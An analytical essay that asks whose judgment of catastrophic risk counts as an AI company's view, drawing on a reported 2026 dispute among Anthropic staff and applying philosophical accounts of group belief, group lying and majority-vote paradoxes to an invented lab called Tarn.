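# Whose Judgment of Risk Counts as an AI Company's

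## The question and the people whose views differ

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence regularly make public statements about how dangerous the technology could become, and governments, journalists and investors quote those statements as what "the company" believes. But a company's executives, researchers, other staff, directors and shareholders can hold quite different views of the same danger. These differences matter most for catastrophic risk, meaning the chance that AI kills very large numbers of people or ends human control over the future. There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate the odds, so outsiders have to rely on someone's judgment, and their estimate can depend on whose judgment they use.

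One clear example comes from Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models. Its founders left OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to start it in 2021, and they have long presented it as the most safety-minded of the leading developers. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who worked on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model), resigned in a thread on the social network X. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked before, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than any human. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not deeply absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's understood it well and carried on because they expected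 any rival to act less responsibly.

Colleagues who had not resigned answered him in public. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, which studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* reprints a post in which Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put his own estimate of the risk above 10% within the next decade. He added that he believed Anthropic was trying its best, but that it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another of the company's safety teams, said he was writing in a personal capacity and not for his employer. He wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, and that "in general, the more senior the employee, the more concerned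 they are." A third safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

Dario Amodei, the chief executive, had put numbers on the danger long before. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) records that when an interviewer asked in September 2025 for his "p(doom)", the probability that AI ends in disaster, he gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". In a Bloomberg interview in June 2026, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), he put the chance of civilisation collapsing at 10 to 25% and argued that Anthropic's actions lower it more than they raise it. Within days of the resignation he said "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him" and then published a plan to keep building. In *I Agree With Jacob*, paddo (2026) took this sequence as proof that the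 two men had never differed over the facts.

Anthropic's reply included no probability. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* quoted a spokesperson who said the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open that AI would bring "both enormous benefits and unprecedented risks". The spokesperson also pointed to the company's testing of models for dangerous abilities, and said the world would benefit from a lawful, verifiable way for the industry to pace its releases.

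Readers at the time disagreed about which of these views was Anthropic's. Newport, a computer scientist and writer, treated Hubinger and Marks as "multiple representatives of an American company", despite Marks's opening line. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* called Hubinger's figure a personal estimate, not a company forecast. Hubinger's wording supports both readings. He used "we" for the belief that AI could kill everyone and "I personally" for the probability, and he never said whether "we" meant Anthropic, its safety researchers or AI developers in general.

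The statements are also hard to compare directly. Hubinger estimated the chance of extinction within ten years, while Amodei estimated the chance of civilisational collapse, with no deadline. Extinction is one way for civilisation to collapse, so anyone who puts the chance of extinction above 10% must put the chance of collapse at least as high. Hubinger's estimate for collapse could therefore be well within Amodei's range or far above it. The spokesperson compared Anthropic's safeguards with those of its competitors, while Hubinger compared them with what a superintelligence would require, and a company can lead its industry and still have no plan that would work. Nobody in the exchange denied the danger, but they openly disagreed about conduct. Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, and neither Hubinger nor the spokesperson accepted that about Anthropic.

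### Who is inside the company

Executives see more of the company than anyone else, since they receive safety results, revenue figures and news of competitors. They control hiring, budgets, public statements and, subject to the board, what the company builds and sells. They also have the most money at stake. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Anthropic's seven cofounders were splitting about $200 billion almost evenly and had pledged to give 80% away. Executives do sometimes put other concerns ahead of profit. Amodei told Bloomberg that holding back Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, had hurt the company commercially, and that cutting off access in China had cost several hundred million dollars. Both claims are his own account of his restraint, though the withholding of Mythos was public.

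Safety researchers see models misbehave firsthand. They run the tests, write up the results and recommend safeguards, and they usually advise on a release without making the final decision. But people tend to choose this work because they already take the danger seriously (Marks wrote that he does it in the hope of making extinction less likely), so a high average risk estimate among them partly reflects who chose the job. Many also own shares in the company whose risks they assess. In the comments under *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, one reader argued that staff with influence over risk assessment should ideally divest. An Anthropic employee replied that holding equity "doesn't affect my decisionmaking that much", which may well be true, though people are bad at noticing their own biases.

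The rest of the staff train models, build products, sell them and keep the servers running, so each sees only part of the company's work. Coxon, who had spent only four months at Anthropic, told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead, but he feared that the pressure to race would make it do so later. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, and he kept shares in OpenAI. One employee controls little beyond his own labour, though a large group has more power if it threatens to withdraw its labour. The staff also changes quickly. Amodei said in the Bloomberg interview that fast growth means hiring many people from big technology companies, and that he spends probably half his time talking to staff about Anthropic's culture. Staff opinion in one year may therefore come from a different set of people than the year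 before.

The board of directors can appoint and dismiss the chief executive, but it meets occasionally and mostly knows what executives choose to tell it. At Anthropic a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can appoint and remove most of the directors, as Amodei explained in the same interview, published in Chinese as Huxiu's *Anthropic CEO阿莫代：AI指数级增长中的安全红线与文明契约* (2026). Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which must legally balance shareholders' interests against a stated public mission, as Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) noted. Directors can be at least as worried as any researcher. Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee on 9 September, the day after Coxon resigned. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quoted him as expecting that people who build superintelligence without more robust alignment "will permanently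 lose control of it". But a board has limited power to act on such a fear. OpenAI's directors dismissed their chief executive in November 2023, and he soon returned to the job.

Investors see accounts, forecasts and legal disclosures, including the prospectus Anthropic published in October 2026 for its public share offering. They control money and, where the investor is Google or Amazon, some of the computing power that runs the models. Bloomberg's interviewer asked Amodei who really made the decisions with backers like these. He answered that he had kept arguing for limits on chip exports to China although some of the chipmakers disagreed. So investors do not dictate what he says about chips, but this is weaker evidence about what happens when a release decision conflicts with a funding target. Investors can lose no more money than they paid for their shares, however much harm falls on other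 people, though they too would die in an extinction.

### Credence, risk tolerance and the decision

Some of the confusion comes from the phrase "risk judgment", which can mean a credence, a risk tolerance or a decision. People who agree on one of these can differ on another. A person's credence is the probability she gives to a claim, such as that releasing a model will lead to a catastrophe. Her risk tolerance is the highest probability of harm she would accept for a given benefit. The decision is whether to approve the release or stop it. On the simplest rule, she approves when her credence is below her tolerance. The example below uses four invented people, with probabilities that are large for a single release to keep the arithmetic easy.

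| Person | Credence in catastrophe | Risk tolerance | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5% | 10% | Approve |
| Ben | 5% | 1% | Stop |
| Chloe | 0.5% | 1% | Approve |
| Dan | 20% | 10% | Stop |

Ana and Ben both put the probability of catastrophe at 5%, but they vote differently. Further tests of the model won't bring them into agreement unless the results move both their estimates below 1% or above 10%. Ana and Chloe vote the same way, although Ana thinks catastrophe is ten times as likely as Chloe does. Grouping people by their votes therefore gives a different result from grouping them by their probability estimates.

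A person's tolerance for risk can come from how they weigh the outcomes rather than from temperament. Let B be the benefit of the release if all goes well and L the loss if it ends in catastrophe, both measured against holding the model back with no harm done. If p is the probability of catastrophe, the release has a positive expected value when (1 − p)B > pL, which rearranges to p < B/(B + L). This limit is Ana's 1/10 for someone who thinks the catastrophe is nine times as bad as the benefit is good, and Ben's 1/100 for someone who thinks it is ninety-nine times as bad.

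This calculation assumes that holding back is safe. Many people at AI companies deny that, because they expect a competitor to go ahead anyway. Let q be the probability of catastrophe if the company holds back. Holding back then has an expected value of −qL instead of zero, and release is the better choice when p < (B + qL)/(B + L). Suppose Ben, for whom L is 99B, comes to believe that rivals make the risk 4.5% even if his company does nothing. His limit rises from 1% to about 5.5%, which is above his 5% estimate, so he approves the release. He is as afraid of the model and cares as much about the catastrophe as before, but he has changed his mind about what competitors would do.

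If p is no greater than q, releasing is the better choice however large L is. So Amodei's 10 to 25% is not by itself a reason against his plan to keep building. That figure covers collapse from all causes connected with AI, and he also believes Anthropic's work lowers it. Someone who believes both could raise the figure to 50% and still carry on. According to City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*, Coxon saw the same reasoning inside Anthropic, where people expected every rival to behave irresponsibly and concluded that they had to get there first, whether or not it was dangerous. The argument is only as good as the estimate of q, which depends on how badly one thinks of one's rivals. Coxon told Axios that he sometimes saw "excessive paranoia" inside Anthropic about OpenAI and China, of a kind that helps to justify pushing ahead.

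The decision at issue also matters. City AM reported that Hubinger thought the risk from current models was low and had in mind superintelligence that arises when AI systems help build their successors. On that view, he could approve next month's model and still put the chance of extinction within the decade above 10%.

Newport, protesting from outside the companies, does not believe that today's language-model agents can become superintelligent on their own, so he thinks extinction by that route is far less likely than Amodei does. Yet he wants the companies to stop work on the riskiest kind of agents because he expects serious harm of a more ordinary sort and sees little benefit to offset it. Much of the wider public alarm was also about how much risk is acceptable. Axios pointed out that almost nobody would accept a 10% chance of disaster from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor.

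### Three questions in one

Asking for "Anthropic's view" can mean asking whose view the company's statements express, whose view its actions follow, or whose view is the best evidence of the danger. The answer may be a different person in each case.

The September 2026 statement came from the spokesperson. A company's official position is what it states through people authorised to speak for it. That position may not match any individual's credence, since the people who write it can leave out anything they disagree about. Amodei is harder to classify because, as chief executive, he has authority to speak for the company, but he also gives interviews about what he personally expects.

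For the company's actions, the relevant judgment is the deciding judgment, that of whoever has the final power to approve or stop the action. Neither Coxon nor Marks claimed to hold that power. Internal dissent is disagreement by people inside the company with the official position or the deciding judgment. An engineer who finds Amodei's 10% absurdly high dissents as much as one who finds it complacent. Until he left, Coxon was a dissenter by this definition, because he disagreed with the decision to keep racing. Hubinger is harder to classify. His figure is compatible with his chief executive's, and his remark about having no plan addressed something the official position left out, without contradicting it.

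Someone in the company who neither speaks for it nor makes its decisions may have the evidence, or people outside it may. AI Impacts, a research group, polled machine learning researchers across the field in 2022. Nolan reported that the typical respondent put the chance of extinction or something similarly severe at 5%, and at 10% when the question was about losing control of advanced AI. Those researchers had less at stake in any one company, but they had not seen the systems of 2026.

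Marks's remark about seniority is limited evidence on this question, because he offered it as a general impression, without figures, and it has several possible explanations. If senior employees worry more because they see more, their views deserve extra weight. But they may worry more because they joined when the company was small and drew mainly people who were already afraid, in which case their concern began before they had seen anything. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reports a third explanation from sceptics, that talk of extinction makes the product seem all-powerful. Coxon, who had already given up his Anthropic shares, denied that the fears were a "marketing stunt", but most of the senior staff Marks had in mind still held their shares.

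## What it means for a company to believe something

A headline that begins "Anthropic believes" doesn't make clear whose belief it reports, and neither does Hubinger's "we". Philosophers call a belief ascribed to an organisation as a whole a group belief. A company has no brain of its own, so if it does believe something, facts about its people, their agreements or its procedures must make that true. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s over which of these it is.

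### Four accounts of group belief

The simplest answer is that a group believes a proposition if and only if all or most of its members believe it. Gilbert and Pilchman, in *Belief, Acceptance, and What Happens in Groups*, call this the simple summative account. It reflects the view of the British philosopher Anthony Quinton, who wrote in 1975 that ascribing a mental state to a group is only an indirect way of ascribing it to the members.

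In many organisations, though, most members have no say in what the organisation thinks. Broncano-Berrocal, in *Pluralistic summativism about group belief*, sets out two repairs. One counts only the opinions of operative members, the Finnish philosopher Raimo Tuomela's term for people with the authority to settle the group's position. The other gives opinions different weights. Broncano-Berrocal imagines a group with ten operative members, two of them experts, where an expert's opinion counts for five points and anyone else's for one. If the two experts agree, they outweigh the other eight members by ten points to eight. On every summative account, a group cannot believe something that none of its members believes.

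Margaret Gilbert thinks a group can believe something that its members may not privately believe. In an example she gives with Daniel Pilchman, Joe remarks on the lovely day to be pleasant, and Karen agrees to be agreeable. When Fred then grumbles about the weather, Karen answers "We think it's a lovely day!" She seems to be right about what "we" think, whatever she and Joe privately think of the weather. Gilbert (1987), in *Modelling collective belief*, called her account the joint acceptance model. In its later form, the members of a group collectively believe a proposition if and only if they are jointly committed to believing it as a body. Andersen (2017) explains this as a commitment to act together in a way that imitates a single person who believes the proposition. The members make this commitment by openly expressing their willingness, so that each knows the others have done the same.

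Once members have agreed on a view, they can rebuke one another for denying it in certain settings. That may be why Samuel Marks opened his post by saying that he wrote in a personal capacity, since someone who speaks only for himself does not break the agreement. Nobody could get every employee's agreement in a large company, but Tuomela's version needs only the operative members to agree. Schwengerer (2022), in *Defending Joint Acceptance Accounts of Group Belief*, gives the example of Apple, where the workers in a local shop belong to the company but a few people at the top decide what it believes.

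Structural accounts start from how an organisation works. In *Three kinds of collective attitudes*, List draws on his work with Philip Pettit to define a group agent as a collection of people organised so that their contributions give the group beliefs and goals, and the group can act on its beliefs to pursue its goals. Its beliefs are the states that represent the world for the group and guide what it does. Pettigrew (2022), in *Believing is said of groups in many ways*, offers the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as an example that fits this account. Its committees gather evidence under fixed rules and pass their findings to further committees, which combine them into the view the panel asserts in its reports.

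Pettigrew also describes a looser version, on which a group believes whatever best explains and predicts its behaviour. He imagines a university where nobody thinks women's work is worth less than men's, but where the pay scales and promotion rules produce the same results as if everyone thought so. On this version, the university believes that women's work is worth less.

The fourth account, Jennifer Lackey's Group Agent Account of 2021, combines a count of heads with a test of people's reasons. Hormio (2022), in *Group Lies and the Narrative Constraint*, reproduces its two conditions. A group believes a proposition if and only if:

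1. a significant percentage of its operative members believe it; and
2. the bases of those members' beliefs, added together, do not form a substantively incoherent set.

A basis is whatever the person's belief rests on, such as a piece of evidence or another belief. Lackey's example for the second condition is an English department that agrees on Sarah Peters as the best candidate for a place. Half the members think she is highly qualified, while the other half think she is highly unqualified and want to sabotage the department. Lackey denies that the department believes she is the best. Lackey's first condition sets no fixed percentage. Hormio, whose account is close to Lackey's, says "significant" usually means more than half, but that the two founders of a five-piece band might be enough to settle what the band thinks is its best song.

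### The accounts applied to one company

Suppose a company called Tarn is about to release a model. The question is whether Tarn believes the risk is low, meaning that the model has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. This question is about how likely Tarn thinks a catastrophe is, not how much risk it would accept. All 8 executives believe the risk is low. All 60 safety researchers believe the chance is higher than 1 in 1,000. Of the 7 directors, 4 agree with the executives and 3 with the researchers. Nobody has asked the other 3,000 staff. No one belongs to two of these groups, so Tarn has 3,075 members.

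On the simple summative account, Tarn believes the risk is low if a majority of its staff, at least 1,538 people, think so. Twelve are already known to think so, so at least 1,526 of the 3,000 other staff, or 50.9%, would have to agree. Tarn believes the opposite if at least 1,475 of those 3,000, or 49.2%, side with the researchers. The 75 people closest to the evidence and the decision therefore make almost no difference. If a few hundred staff have no opinion, there may be no majority either way, in which case Tarn has no belief on the matter.

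Counting only operative members requires deciding who they are. If they are the executives and directors, 12 of 15 think the risk is low, and so does Tarn. If they are the safety researchers, none of the 60 thinks so. If they are all 75, only 16% do. Weighting does not remove the problem. Suppose each executive or director counts w times as much as a researcher, and other staff don't count. The "low" side then has 12w points and the "high" side has 60 + 3w, so the "low" side wins only if w is more than about 6.7. Someone still has to decide whether a director's opinion about a model's dangers should count about seven times as much as that of a person who tested it.

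On the joint acceptance account, nothing so far gives Tarn a belief. Suppose the executives and directors meet and agree to let "the risk is low" stand as the company's view, and the three doubtful directors openly go along with it. Tarn then believes the risk is low, although nobody has changed their mind.

On the structural account, what Tarn believes depends on its procedures. Suppose its rules send the researchers' estimate to a risk committee, whose figure determines how widely Tarn offers the model. The committee records a risk of 1 in 50, and Tarn restricts the model to a few customers and pays for constant monitoring. Tarn then believes the risk is high, even though 12 of its 15 leaders do not. If Tarn instead ignores the estimate and sells the model to everyone, its behaviour fits a belief that the risk is low. But Tarn could behave the same way if it believed the risk was high and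 was willing to take it, so the looser structural account, which relies on behaviour alone, is a poor guide to what a company thinks about danger.

If the operative members in Lackey's account are the executives and directors, 12 of the 15 think the risk is low, which satisfies the first condition. But suppose four of the executives think so because they believe the model is too weak to do serious harm, while the other four think it is extremely capable but trust its safeguards. Together, these reasons are inconsistent about how capable the model is, so the second condition fails and Tarn does not believe that the risk is low.

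| Account | What settles the matter at Tarn | Does Tarn believe the risk is low? |
|---|---|---|
| Simple summative | The views of 3,000 other staff | Unknown |
| Summative, leaders operative | 12 of 15 think so | Yes |
| Summative, researchers operative | 0 of 60 think so | No, it believes the risk is high |
| Joint acceptance | An open agreement among the leaders | Yes, once they agree |
| Structural | The committee's figure of 1 in 50, if it governs the release | No, it believes the risk is high |
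| Group Agent Account, leaders operative | The leaders' beliefs and their reasons | No, because the reasons conflict |

Both Pettigrew and Broncano-Berrocal think Lackey's second condition is too strict. Pettigrew imagines scientists who all accept the same theory, half because they think it simpler than its rival and half because they think it explains more. Each half denies the other's premises. Yet the community teaches the theory, funds work on it and hires people who can use it, and the natural explanation is that the community believes it. Broncano-Berrocal imagines three students measuring the angles of an equilateral triangle. The first correctly gets 60 degrees for each angle, the second gets 61 by misreading, and the third gets 62 from a faulty protractor. All three conclude that the angles, and therefore the sides, are equal. It would be odd to deny that the group believes this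 just because the students' measurements conflict.

By the same reasoning, Tarn's executives might well share a belief that counts as Tarn's, since they would plan and budget alike whatever their reasons. But even if Lackey is wrong about belief, an outsider should want to know whether her condition is met. The model cannot be both too weak to do harm and extremely capable, so at least four of the eight executives are relying on a false reason, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

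Hormio removes some of the conflict by letting the operative members vary with the subject. In a school, she points out, teachers are operative on teaching but not on planning the meals. At Tarn, the researchers might be operative on how dangerous the model is, and the executives and directors on whether to release it. Tarn could then believe without contradiction that the risk is high and that the release is acceptable. This fits the difference between credence and risk tolerance, but it depends on Tarn having given the researchers the job of settling its view. If they only advise, the case for treating them as operative is weaker.

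### The objection from group lies

Lackey's main argument against joint acceptance starts from the fact that companies lie. *Group belief*, published by Oxford University Press, gives her short version, which uses a lightly fictionalised Philip Morris. The tobacco company's directors all know and believe the evidence that smoking is addictive and causes lung cancer. Because of the money at stake, they openly agree that the company's official position will be that smoking is neither highly addictive nor harmful, and they publish this in their advertising.

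1. A group lies only if it states something that it believes to be false.
2. If a group's operative members jointly accept a claim as the group's view, the group believes the claim.
3. The directors jointly accepted that smoking is harmless.
4. So, by 2 and 3, Philip Morris believed that smoking is harmless.
5. So, by 1 and 4, it did not lie when it said so.
6. But it did lie.
7. So 2, which is the joint acceptance account, is false.

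Schwengerer defends joint acceptance by rejecting step 6. He agrees that Philip Morris did something wrong, but he thinks the wrong lies in how it formed its belief. On one reading of the case, the company itself has the scientific evidence but believes the opposite. It then fails to do what people expect of anyone whose word they rely on, which is to fit their beliefs to their evidence. On another reading, only the individual directors have the evidence, because they have also jointly accepted that the studies do not exist or are unreliable. The company's beliefs are then consistent, but it lacks evidence that a tobacco company ought to have. Schwengerer compares it to a physicist who protects a pet theory by skipping every talk and article that might refute it. On his view, groups can still lie when they agree on one thing and tell the public another.

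This reply preserves the blame, but it has a serious problem. On Schwengerer's view, a board that wants to deceive the public lies only if it keeps the truth as its agreed view, so it can avoid lying by making its internal agreement match its advertising. Hyska (2023), in *On Group Lies and Lying to Oneself*, raises the same worry about accounts that make group belief depend on voluntary acts such as votes, since a shrewd group could then adjust its beliefs to suit its statements. "It formed its belief badly" is also a strange description of the directors in the example, who knew the truth and agreed to hide it.

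Other defences are less direct. Critics had already objected that people can choose a joint commitment but not a belief. According to Broncano-Berrocal, Gilbert replies that the members choose to enter the commitment, but the group they form by doing so is what holds the belief, so it does not follow that the group chose its belief. Gilbert and Pilchman warn more generally against judging group belief by theories developed for individuals. They were not answering Lackey, but a defender could say that her step 6 relies on what lying looks like in a single person. *Joint Commitment and Collective Belief* proposes changing the account so that people collectively believe a proposition when they are jointly committed to it as true. Directors who settle on a falsehood for money arguably have no such commitment, in which case the change would weaken Lackey's example.

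Some philosophers hold that groups don't believe claims but accept them, which means adopting them as premises for what to say and do. When the claim is about risk, "accepts" is often more accurate than "believes." After the leaders' meeting, "Tarn has adopted the position that the risk is low" is true on any theory of group belief, and it implies nothing about what the leaders think.

Pettigrew answers the tobacco case differently. He allows that a company could set up its procedures so that, in one sense, it believed its product was safe, but he denies that this would excuse it. He imagines pouring a guest a drink from a bottle in the fridge just as a housemate messages him. In the visible part of the message, the housemate warns that one of the bottles contains white spirit, a paint thinner. He does not open the message to find out which one, and the guest falls ill. He is responsible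 because he avoided finding out, and a company that arranges not to learn about its product's dangers is responsible in the same way.

Lackey's account implies, as she wants, that Philip Morris believes smoking is harmful, since its directors all believe this for the same reasons. But the account has its own awkward result, which Hyska points out. Suppose all 15 of Tarn's leaders privately think the risk is high, on the same evidence, but each assumes the other 14 think it is low. On Lackey's account, Tarn believes the risk is high. Yet each leader, if asked, would say Tarn believes it is low, so Tarn is wrong about its own belief.

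### Aggregate, common and corporate attitudes

The accounts differ so much on Tarn partly because they describe different things. List distinguishes three kinds of attitude that people ascribe to groups using the same words.

An aggregate attitude is a summary of the members' attitudes by some rule, such as the majority view or the average of their credences. Different rules can give different summaries, so an aggregate attitude exists only relative to a rule. An outsider can work one out without the members knowing or caring, and it need not be consistent as one person's beliefs should be. An outsider can also infer one from the members' behaviour. If Tarn's staff traded bets that paid $1 if there was a serious accident with the model, a price of 20 cents would suggest an aggregate credence of about 20%.

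A group has a common attitude when every member holds it, believes that the others hold it, believes that the others believe this too, and so on. Tarn's 60 researchers all think the risk is high, but if each has kept quiet about it, they do not yet have a common belief. They get one by saying so in the same room. Having one affects what they are likely to do, because some people will object only if they know that others would join them. List notes that groups can also be wrong about what their members think. A survey found that in 1968 most white American adults greatly overestimated how many other whites supported racial segregation.

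A corporate attitude belongs to an organisation as an agent, so companies, courts and states can have one but the people who happen to be in Times Square cannot. The structural account describes corporate attitudes, and List thinks the attitudes of Gilbert's jointly committed groups are closer to this kind than to the other two. The summative accounts describe aggregate attitudes. If a staff survey at Tarn found that most people think the risk is low while its risk committee works from a figure of 1 in 50, "Tarn believes the risk is low" and "Tarn believes the risk is high" would each be true in a different sense. List asks people to say which kind of attitude they mean.

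### "The lab believes its model is safe"

Pettigrew goes further and argues that people should stop ascribing beliefs to groups wherever misunderstanding is likely, because hearers often cannot tell what the speaker means, even when they know whether the ascription is aggregate or corporate. An aggregate ascription leaves open whose views it sums up, how many of those people must agree and on exactly what. A corporate one may describe how the organisation functions, what best explains its behaviour, what its official rules produce or what its members agreed informally.

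Ambiguity does little harm when context removes it, as with "bank", or when the possible meanings are similar. Pettigrew thinks that claims about group belief often meet neither condition. Suppose someone says that Bangladesh believes Russia's invasion of Ukraine is just, and this is true of its top officials but not of its citizens. A foreign listener who knows little about the country may take it as a fact about 170 million people and treat Bangladeshis worse as a result, even though the speaker was honest and well informed and the listener trusted a reliable source.

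The sentence "the lab believes its model is safe" is true of Tarn's executives and most of its directors, if "safe" means that the risk is low. It is false of the people who tested the model, and nobody knows whether it is true of the staff as a whole. The sentence may mean only that the leaders agreed on wording, or that the release procedure ended in approval.

There is a further catch in what people must agree on. Pettigrew imagines 100 testers who watch the same 100 safety tests on a batch of pencil sharpeners. Each tester believes that the batch passed all but one of the tests, and each has doubts about a different one. So none of them believes that the batch is safe, yet for every test 99 of the 100 believe that the batch passed it, and Pettigrew thinks the group does believe the batch is safe. If Tarn's researchers were in that position, "the lab believes its model is safe" could be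 true without a single researcher willing to say so. (The next section explains how majorities produce such results.)

Even when one person calls something "safe", they may mean that they think harm is unlikely or that they find the risk tolerable. How many people must agree before a company counts as believing something also depends on what the listener will do with the answer. Pettigrew would tell a curious friend that a nurse believes a patient is fit for surgery if the nurse were 70% confident, but he would not say that to the surgeon. Similarly, 12 of 15 leaders might be enough for a historian of the company but too few for a regulator deciding whether to allow the release.

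A minister who hears the sentence will probably assume that the lab's experts examined the model and found it safe, because that reading would make the sentence useful. At Tarn, that assumption would be badly wrong, even though the executive who said the sentence could be completely sincere.

So the sentence fails Pettigrew's test, and it is easy to replace with a slightly longer one: "All eight executives and four of the seven directors think the chance of a catastrophe is below 1 in 1,000, and all sixty safety researchers think it is higher." Structural beliefs are harder to replace, and Pettigrew admits that spelling them out can be long-winded. A company's paperwork helps here too, since "the risk committee recorded 1 in 50" is short and can be checked.

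One objection is that the change would protect companies. If nobody could say that Philip Morris believed smoking was harmful, nobody could say that it lied, and Hyska notes this consequence for anyone who denies that groups have beliefs. Pettigrew proposes only a rule about wording for cases where hearers are likely to be misled, and he does not deny that groups have beliefs. Under his rule, critics could still say that "every director knew that smoking causes cancer, and they agreed to tell customers it was harmless", which is a more damaging accusation than "Philip Morris lied". His proposal works less well for headlines, where space is short, and treaties, where the parties want a vague phrase. Writers will keep attributing beliefs to groups there, and readers will have to ask whose views are being described.

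### An agency head against the agency's scientists

Hormio discusses a real case in which the leader of an expert organisation contradicted its experts. In 2019 a former coal lobbyist became administrator of the United States Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). On taking the job he announced that climate change was "not a top one environmental crisis", although the agency's scientists had written otherwise in reports for years.

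Philosophers recognise two ways for a group to assert something. Its members can make a joint statement, or an authorised spokesperson can speak for it without consulting anyone first. Lackey accepts that a spokesperson can assert something for the group even if every member protests, and she takes this as a reason to choose spokespeople carefully. Hormio agrees, but notes that EPA staff had no say in the choice because elected politicians appoint the administrator. The administrator had the authority to discuss the agency's priorities, so his claim became the EPA's.

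It is harder to say whether the EPA lied. By Lackey's definition, a group lies when it states something it believes to be false and intends to be deceptive about it. The administrator may have believed the whole announcement, but Hormio says the EPA still lied. Her test for honest statements by organisations that claim expertise, the narrative constraint, has two parts. First, a statement must not conflict with the group's earlier statements, its knowledge or the beliefs of the members responsible for the subject, unless the group gives a coherent reason for the change. Second, the group must have formed its position in good faith from the best available evidence. New findings would have justified the EPA's change of position, but there were none, so the announcement failed the first part. Hormio considers it deceptive because what the agency said did not match what it knew.

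This verdict raises two difficulties. Hormio's test sets out what a statement needs in order to be honest, and a statement can fail it without being a lie. Elsewhere she allows for confusion, honest mistakes and talk that disregards the truth. She also says that repetition helps to separate a lie from a mistake, but here she discusses a single announcement.

The other difficulty is that the administrator was ranking climate change against other problems. A ranking depends on science, but also on what one cares about and can act on. By Hormio's own reasoning, an organisation's leaders are the operative members on how to respond to the science. She says it would be different if an oil company accepted climate science in its advertisements but argued against immediate action on economic grounds. The administrator's claim falls somewhere between that and denying the science. So it is fair to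 say that the EPA, through its head, misrepresented the weight of its scientists' findings. Calling this a lie means accepting that an agency can intend to deceive when perhaps nobody in it does.

Hyska's example shows why some philosophers want to accept that. A drug company's spokesperson is unexpectedly asked whether its opioid pill is safe when someone crushes the coating. She guesses that the company thinks so and says yes. The board knows from confidential tests, which she has never seen, that it is not. The company has asserted something that, on Lackey's account, it does not believe. Nobody intended to deceive anyone, so on many theories of group intention it has not lied. Hyska then adds an executive who kept the spokesperson ignorant on purpose, so that no one could accuse the company of lying. It would be perverse if this cleared the company of lying. An AI company whose press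 office never sees its safety results could be suspected of doing the same.

Hormio's other main example is closer to Tarn. The directors of an invented oil company sincerely reject climate science for ideological reasons. After their own scientists confirm the science in an internal report, the directors publish an advertisement calling it unreliable. She counts the advertisement as a lie because the scientists are the operative members on whether the science is sound. If Tarn's researchers have the same role, a public statement that the risk is low is a lie even if all eight executives believe it.

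That conclusion would be too quick for Tarn. The oil company's directors ignored a scientific consensus, but no estimate of catastrophic risk from AI rests on comparable measurements. Tarn's executives might have good reasons for a lower figure, but Hormio's test requires them to give those reasons. To pass, their statement would have to mention that the safety team disagrees and explain why the executives think it is wrong. Tarn could also pass the coherence part of the test by saying less, because that part applies only to what a group states. Anthropic's spokesperson, for example, stated no probability in September 2026 that could conflict with Hubinger's.

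## How a decision rule turns several judgments into one

A company has to release a model or hold it back, however much its people disagree. It uses a decision rule, such as a majority vote or a veto, to turn their separate judgments into one action. Changing the rule can reverse the outcome even if nobody changes their mind.

### A contradiction from consistent voters

Suppose Tarn adopts a written policy to hold back its next model if the model is dangerously capable and its safeguards fall short, and to release it otherwise. The executives, a board committee and the safety team have one vote each. The executives think the model is dangerously capable but trust the safeguards. The committee thinks the safeguards fall short but doubts that the model is dangerously capable. The safety team is worried about both its capabilities and its safeguards.

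| | Dangerously capable? | Safeguards fall short? | Hold back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executives | Yes | No | No |
| Board committee | No | Yes | No |
| Safety team | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each voter applies the policy correctly, but the majority votes, taken together, contradict it. If Tarn has the voters decide each of the two premises and applies its policy to the results, it holds the model back. If the voters apply the policy privately and vote on the conclusion, Tarn releases the model.

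The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager noticed this pattern in courts with several judges. In their example, retold in List and Pettit's *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002), two of three judges find that there was a valid contract and two find that the defendant's conduct would breach such a contract, but only one finds both. The defendant is liable if the court votes on the premises, but not if it votes on the verdict. Lawyers call this conflict between procedures the doctrinal paradox. List and Pettit drew a more general lesson, known as the discursive dilemma, that a group that takes a majority vote on every question can end up with views that contradict one another. Mongin (2012) insists that these are separate problems. Pettigrew's pencil sharpener example has the same structure as Tarn's vote, but with a hundred premises instead of two.

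The group can even reach a conclusion that every voter rejects. List and Pettit imagine a firm owned by its workers, who must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to buy it if the danger is serious, the guard would work and the loss of pay is bearable. Each of three workers rejects a different one of these premises, so all three oppose the purchase. But each premise passes by two votes to one, so voting on the premises approves it.

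A group can also contradict itself over several months. In another of their examples, a political party votes to cut taxes in January and to spend more on defence in June, then has to decide in September whether to cut spending elsewhere. An AI company could similarly define a dangerous ability in one meeting, accept test results in another and approve a release in a third, with a different majority each time.

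### List and Pettit's impossibility theorem

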